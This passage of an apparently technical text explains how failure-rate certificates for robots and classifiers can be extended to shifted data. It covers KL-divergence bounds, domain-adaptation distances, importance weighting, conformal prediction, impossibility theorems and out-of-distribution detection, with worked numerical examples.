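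The definition of failure matters as much as the number of failures. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) combines real environments with artificial ones from a generative model. It reports an upper limit of 0.1676 on the average share of twelve planned manoeuvres that a simulated drone fails to complete before a collision. The paper presents this as successful navigation through at least 83.24% of new environments on average. But a drone that crashed in every environment after completing ten manoeuvres would have an average of 0.1667 and satisfy the limit. A safety case would need any collision to count as failing all twelve manoeuvres.

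The guarantee is an average over environments, so a household robot with a certified failure rate of 7% could fail every day in about one home in 14 and never in the others.

### Certificates that hold within a stated distance

A certificate from a simulator, or from one set of buildings, does not automatically apply to another source. Majumdar and colleagues extend it to every source within a chosen distance B of the training source, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If R is the failure rate under the training source D and R′ the rate under the new source D′, then

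kl(R′ ‖ R) ≤ KL(D′ ‖ D) ≤ B.

The left-hand inequality holds because sorting environments into "the robot fails" and "the robot succeeds" discards information, and discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The analyst substitutes the PAC-Bayes bound for R and finds the largest R′ that satisfies the inequality.

In the experiment, the training obstacles tended to be small, and the new ones averaged 11 centimetres larger in radius. The researchers chose both distributions, so they could calculate the divergence between them exactly, and they set B to that value, 0.0819.

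| Training environments | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified failure limit, training source | 10.7% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Certified limit, any source within B | 27.6% | 23.8% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Measured failure rate, new source | 8.1% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Certified limit after training on the new source | 17.0% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 9.6% |

The certificate was valid but loose, and more data from the training source would not have tightened it much. The true failure rate under that source was about 5.5%, and this B allows a rate of about 17% under the new source, however many training environments the developers collect. Using 500 environments from the new source gave a tighter limit than using 10,000 from the training source.

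The penalty is proportionally larger when the failure rate is low. Suppose a pedestrian brake misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 under the training source. A shift of B = 0.0819 would raise that limit to about 1.9%, 190 times the original. To keep the limit below two in 10,000, B would have to be at most about 0.00004.

Data from different hospitals differ much more than the two sets of obstacles do. The lowest rate of hospital recognition that Grisi and colleagues found for pathology models was 91%. If a classifier recognises each of two hospitals at that rate, the KL divergence between their data is at least 1.9. With a divergence of 1.9, a certified error of 5% at one hospital would allow an error of up to 80% at the other.

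### Distances that depend on the model

Much of that distance may be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore use a distance that counts only differences to which the classifiers can respond. For every classifier in a family H, the error at a new source B satisfies

error at B ≤ error at A + ½ d(A, B) + λ.

The distance d depends on how often two classifiers from H disagree on inputs from A and how often they disagree on inputs from B. It is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of classifiers in H. Its main advantage is that engineers can estimate it without labels, by training a classifier to tell A's inputs from B's. The more mistakes the best such classifier makes, the smaller the distance.

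The estimate needs a lot of data when H is large. If H has a VC dimension of 1,000, the published formula requires about 260 million unlabelled inputs from each source to reduce the allowance for sampling error to five percentage points.

λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on A and B. Estimating it requires labels from B, however much unlabelled data is available. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where adaptation is worth trying. If two hospitals recorded pneumonia differently and so labelled the same kind of image in opposite ways, every classifier would be wrong about those images at one of the hospitals, and λ would be large.

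Some developers try to reduce d by training a network to hide the source of its inputs while still performing the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this can remove information the task needs and cannot supply labels where the original source has no information. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a counterexample in which hiding the source and achieving a low error at A do not ensure a low error in the new environment.

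For example, suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals, A and B, are ill, and the network gives one internal code to A's healthy patients and B's ill ones, and another to A's ill patients and B's healthy ones. The code then doesn't indicate which hospital a patient is from, but a classifier that uses it to diagnose every patient at A correctly will misdiagnose every patient at B.

### Reweighting the old data

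If engineers know how much more common each kind of input is at B than at A, they can correct for the difference. They give each test case x from A the weight

w(x) = probability of x at B / probability of x at A,

and average the weighted errors. This method, importance weighting, assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. It also requires that every input found at B can occur at A.

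The earlier estimate of a 40% miss rate for the Dresden lung-clot detector is an example of this method. It was for a hospital where half the patients have clots in medium-sized branches and half in the smallest, so it amounts to giving the 136 central clots in the test a weight of 0, the 303 in medium-sized branches 0.84 and the 72 in the smallest 3.5. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar shortcut for a second hospital that shares other data on each patient but, for one sensitive characteristic, reveals only the proportion of its patients who have it. That proportion is enough to calculate the weights if patients who match on the characteristic are alike at both hospitals.

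Unequal weights make the data less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the Dresden example, this gives a sample size of 233 instead of 511. Hoeffding's allowance at δ = 0.05 rises from 5.4 to 8.0 percentage points, so the upper limit on the miss rate is about 48%.

The weights for images are unknown, but engineers can estimate them by training a classifier to recognise an image's source. If the classifier gives an image the probability p of coming from B, the image's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This works only when the classifier is often unsure. Zech and colleagues' network recognised almost every Mount Sinai image, so nearly all the images would have a weight close to zero and a handful would determine the result.

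Reweighting cannot account for anything that appears in the new source but never appeared in the old one. For example, reweighting Waymo's surface-street miles cannot produce a crash rate for closed freeway construction zones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a limit on the error rate. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car in front. Engineers run it on n held-out cases and sort its errors by size, smallest first. For a target coverage of 1 − α, they take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. The system then reports its estimate ± q. With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error.

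If the new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the true distance with at least 90% probability. The data need only be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption.

The 90% is an average over possible held-out sets, and there is no separate δ. With 100 held-out cases, about one set in 20 gives an interval that covers less than about 85% of future cases. A very low miss rate α also needs many cases. A rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999, because with fewer the interval is infinitely wide.

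Tibshirani and colleagues combined the method with importance weights. Each held-out error counts in proportion to its weight, and the new input has a share of its own, which the method treats as an infinitely large error:

share of the new input x = w(x) / (Σ wᵢ + w(x)).

If this share exceeds α, the interval is infinite, so the system gives no usable answer for an input too unlike the held-out data.

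The researchers tested the method on 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of test cases from the same source but only 82.2% after an artificial shift in two of the five inputs. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The conditions were favourable, since there were only five inputs and the researchers had created the shift themselves. Even so, one estimation method sometimes gave a measurement a probability of 1 of coming from the shifted set, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the probabilities.

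*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to label shift, where the prevalence of a disease changes but its appearance does not. For a move from Mount Sinai to NIH, each pneumonia case would get a weight of about 0.035 and each case without pneumonia about 1.5.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the requirement to know how the data have shifted. The engineers fix the weights in advance, for instance by giving each case 99% of the weight of the next more recent one. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is then at most

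2 Σ wᵢ TVᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the source of case i and the source of the new case. After a sudden change, such as a new scanner, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ once k new cases have arrived. It takes about 300 new labelled cases to bring this below five percentage points.

On Australian electricity data from the 1990s, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of cases, and weighted intervals covered about 89%. The shift can be larger between places than over time. When the researchers used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 presidential vote elsewhere, ordinary intervals covered 74.3% of cases.

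Barber and colleagues note that the loss adds to α, which is serious when α is very small. If a system is allowed to miss one case in 10,000, a loss of one percentage point makes the guaranteed limit on its miss rate about 100 times higher. They also state that if the new source is nothing like the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

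Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a stronger result about algorithms that receive labelled examples from A and unlabelled ones from B. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance d, and a small λ. Covariate shift with just one of the others does not guarantee a low error at B. For either pair, any such algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions but in which the error at B is at least 50% with probability at least one half. A small d and a small λ are enough together, even without covariate shift.

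The proof uses two worlds that the algorithm cannot distinguish. The inputs are positions on a line. A's inputs lie at odd-numbered marks and all have the label 0, while B's lie at even-numbered marks. B's labels are all 0 in one world and all 1 in the other. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier, and the classifier's two error rates on B add up to 100%. In at least one world, its error rate on B is therefore 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input appears at both A and B.

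Two related examples show that reweighting can either eliminate a classifier's errors on B or make it wrong on every input there. In both, A's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with labels of 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. B contains only inputs above 0.9, and the available classifiers can switch from 1 to 0 once. The best classifier for A switches at 0.7, so it predicts 0 for every input in B. If B's labels are 1, as A's data suggest, this classifier is always wrong on B, while one trained on reweighted data is always right. If B's labels are 0, the results are reversed. Covariate shift fails in the second case, but nothing in the data reveals this.

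These are worst cases, and real images do not have labels that alternate between neighbouring points. Stronger assumptions can make adaptation possible, but Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although in some settings most of these samples can be unlabelled. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation can change drastically if the algorithm also gets some labels from B.

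### Algorithms that may decline

An algorithm can decline to certify some new sources. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a procedure that examines labelled data from A and unlabelled data from B, then either rejects or returns a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it returns must have error at most ψ(λ) + ε at B, where ψ is a stated function and ε a chosen tolerance. The procedure may reject only if it detects a shift, so one that always rejects does not satisfy the definition.

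This suits a safety case well, because a rejection means only that the developer has no certificate for the new site and must test there. It is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the guarantee still includes λ. If B's labels are all 1, λ is close to 100%, so the procedure could accept and the limit would be worthless. The safety case would therefore still need an argument that one classifier can serve both sites. The definition also allows rejection over a harmless difference, such as the shape of the metal tokens on X-rays.

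### Who shows that the distance is small enough?

Majumdar and colleagues knew the distance between their two sources because they had created both. A safety assessor would ask how the manufacturer knows the distance for real homes or roads, and in general the manufacturer cannot measure it. Ben-David and colleagues point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples do not give accurate estimates of the KL or total variation distance without assumptions about the distributions. As with hospitals, a classifier that recognises the source can only show that the distance is too large.

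The KL divergence is especially sensitive to rare conditions. If glass doors appear in 1% of real buildings and in none of the training environments, the divergence is infinite and the certificate provides no guarantee. If they appear in one training environment in a million, that mismatch alone produces a divergence of 0.082, slightly more than the whole allowance in the obstacle experiment.

A limit on ratios is often easier to defend. If no kind of environment is more than k times as common in use as in training, then

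R′ ≤ k × R.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a certified failure rate of one in 10,000 over a random sample of warehouses, and the manufacturer sells it only for cold stores, which make up a fifth of the sample. Then k is 5, so the limit for cold stores is five times the certified rate, or one in 2,000. The limit rises only in proportion to k, so a low failure rate stays low. The operator can also help to make the claim true by controlling the site, for example by keeping aisles at a minimum width and banning glass doors. An assessor can check such rules by inspection, which is not possible for a KL divergence.

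Manufacturers have much less control over public roads and hospital patients. They need samples from the place of use, and once they have them, a direct test is usually better than an estimate of distance. If failures would be dangerous, engineers can scan a random sample of real sites and run the robot in simulated copies. The safety case then has to show that the copies behave like the originals, since the box-pushing results suggest that this cannot be assumed.

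### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

A robot can also check for unfamiliar conditions as it works, and stop or call for help when it finds them. Suppose a controller fails in at most 1% of environments like those in training, 2% of real environments are unlike them, and the engineers assume it always fails there. Its overall failure rate is then at most about 3%. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar environments lowers that limit to about 1.2%. If the detector also raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar environments, the robot will stop in 6.7% of all environments. If one stop in 20 is dangerous, the limit rises to about 1.5%.

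Engineers can control the false-alarm rate with conformal prediction. They calculate an unfamiliarity score for each of 999 familiar inputs and set the alarm threshold at the 950th smallest score. A new familiar input then has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm.

The detection rate has no such guarantee, because it depends on inputs that nobody has collected. If the detector flagged all of 29 randomly drawn unfamiliar environments, that would support a detection rate of at least 90% at δ = 0.05, but only for the population the engineers sampled. An input can also look familiar and still cause an error, and a detector of this kind would not flag it.

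False alarms can also do harm, as when SMIRK's anomaly filter rejected images of a road worker. The fallback can fail too, as it did when a remote assistant gave the Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer about a school bus. An estimate of the system's failure rate therefore has to include the assistants' error rate.
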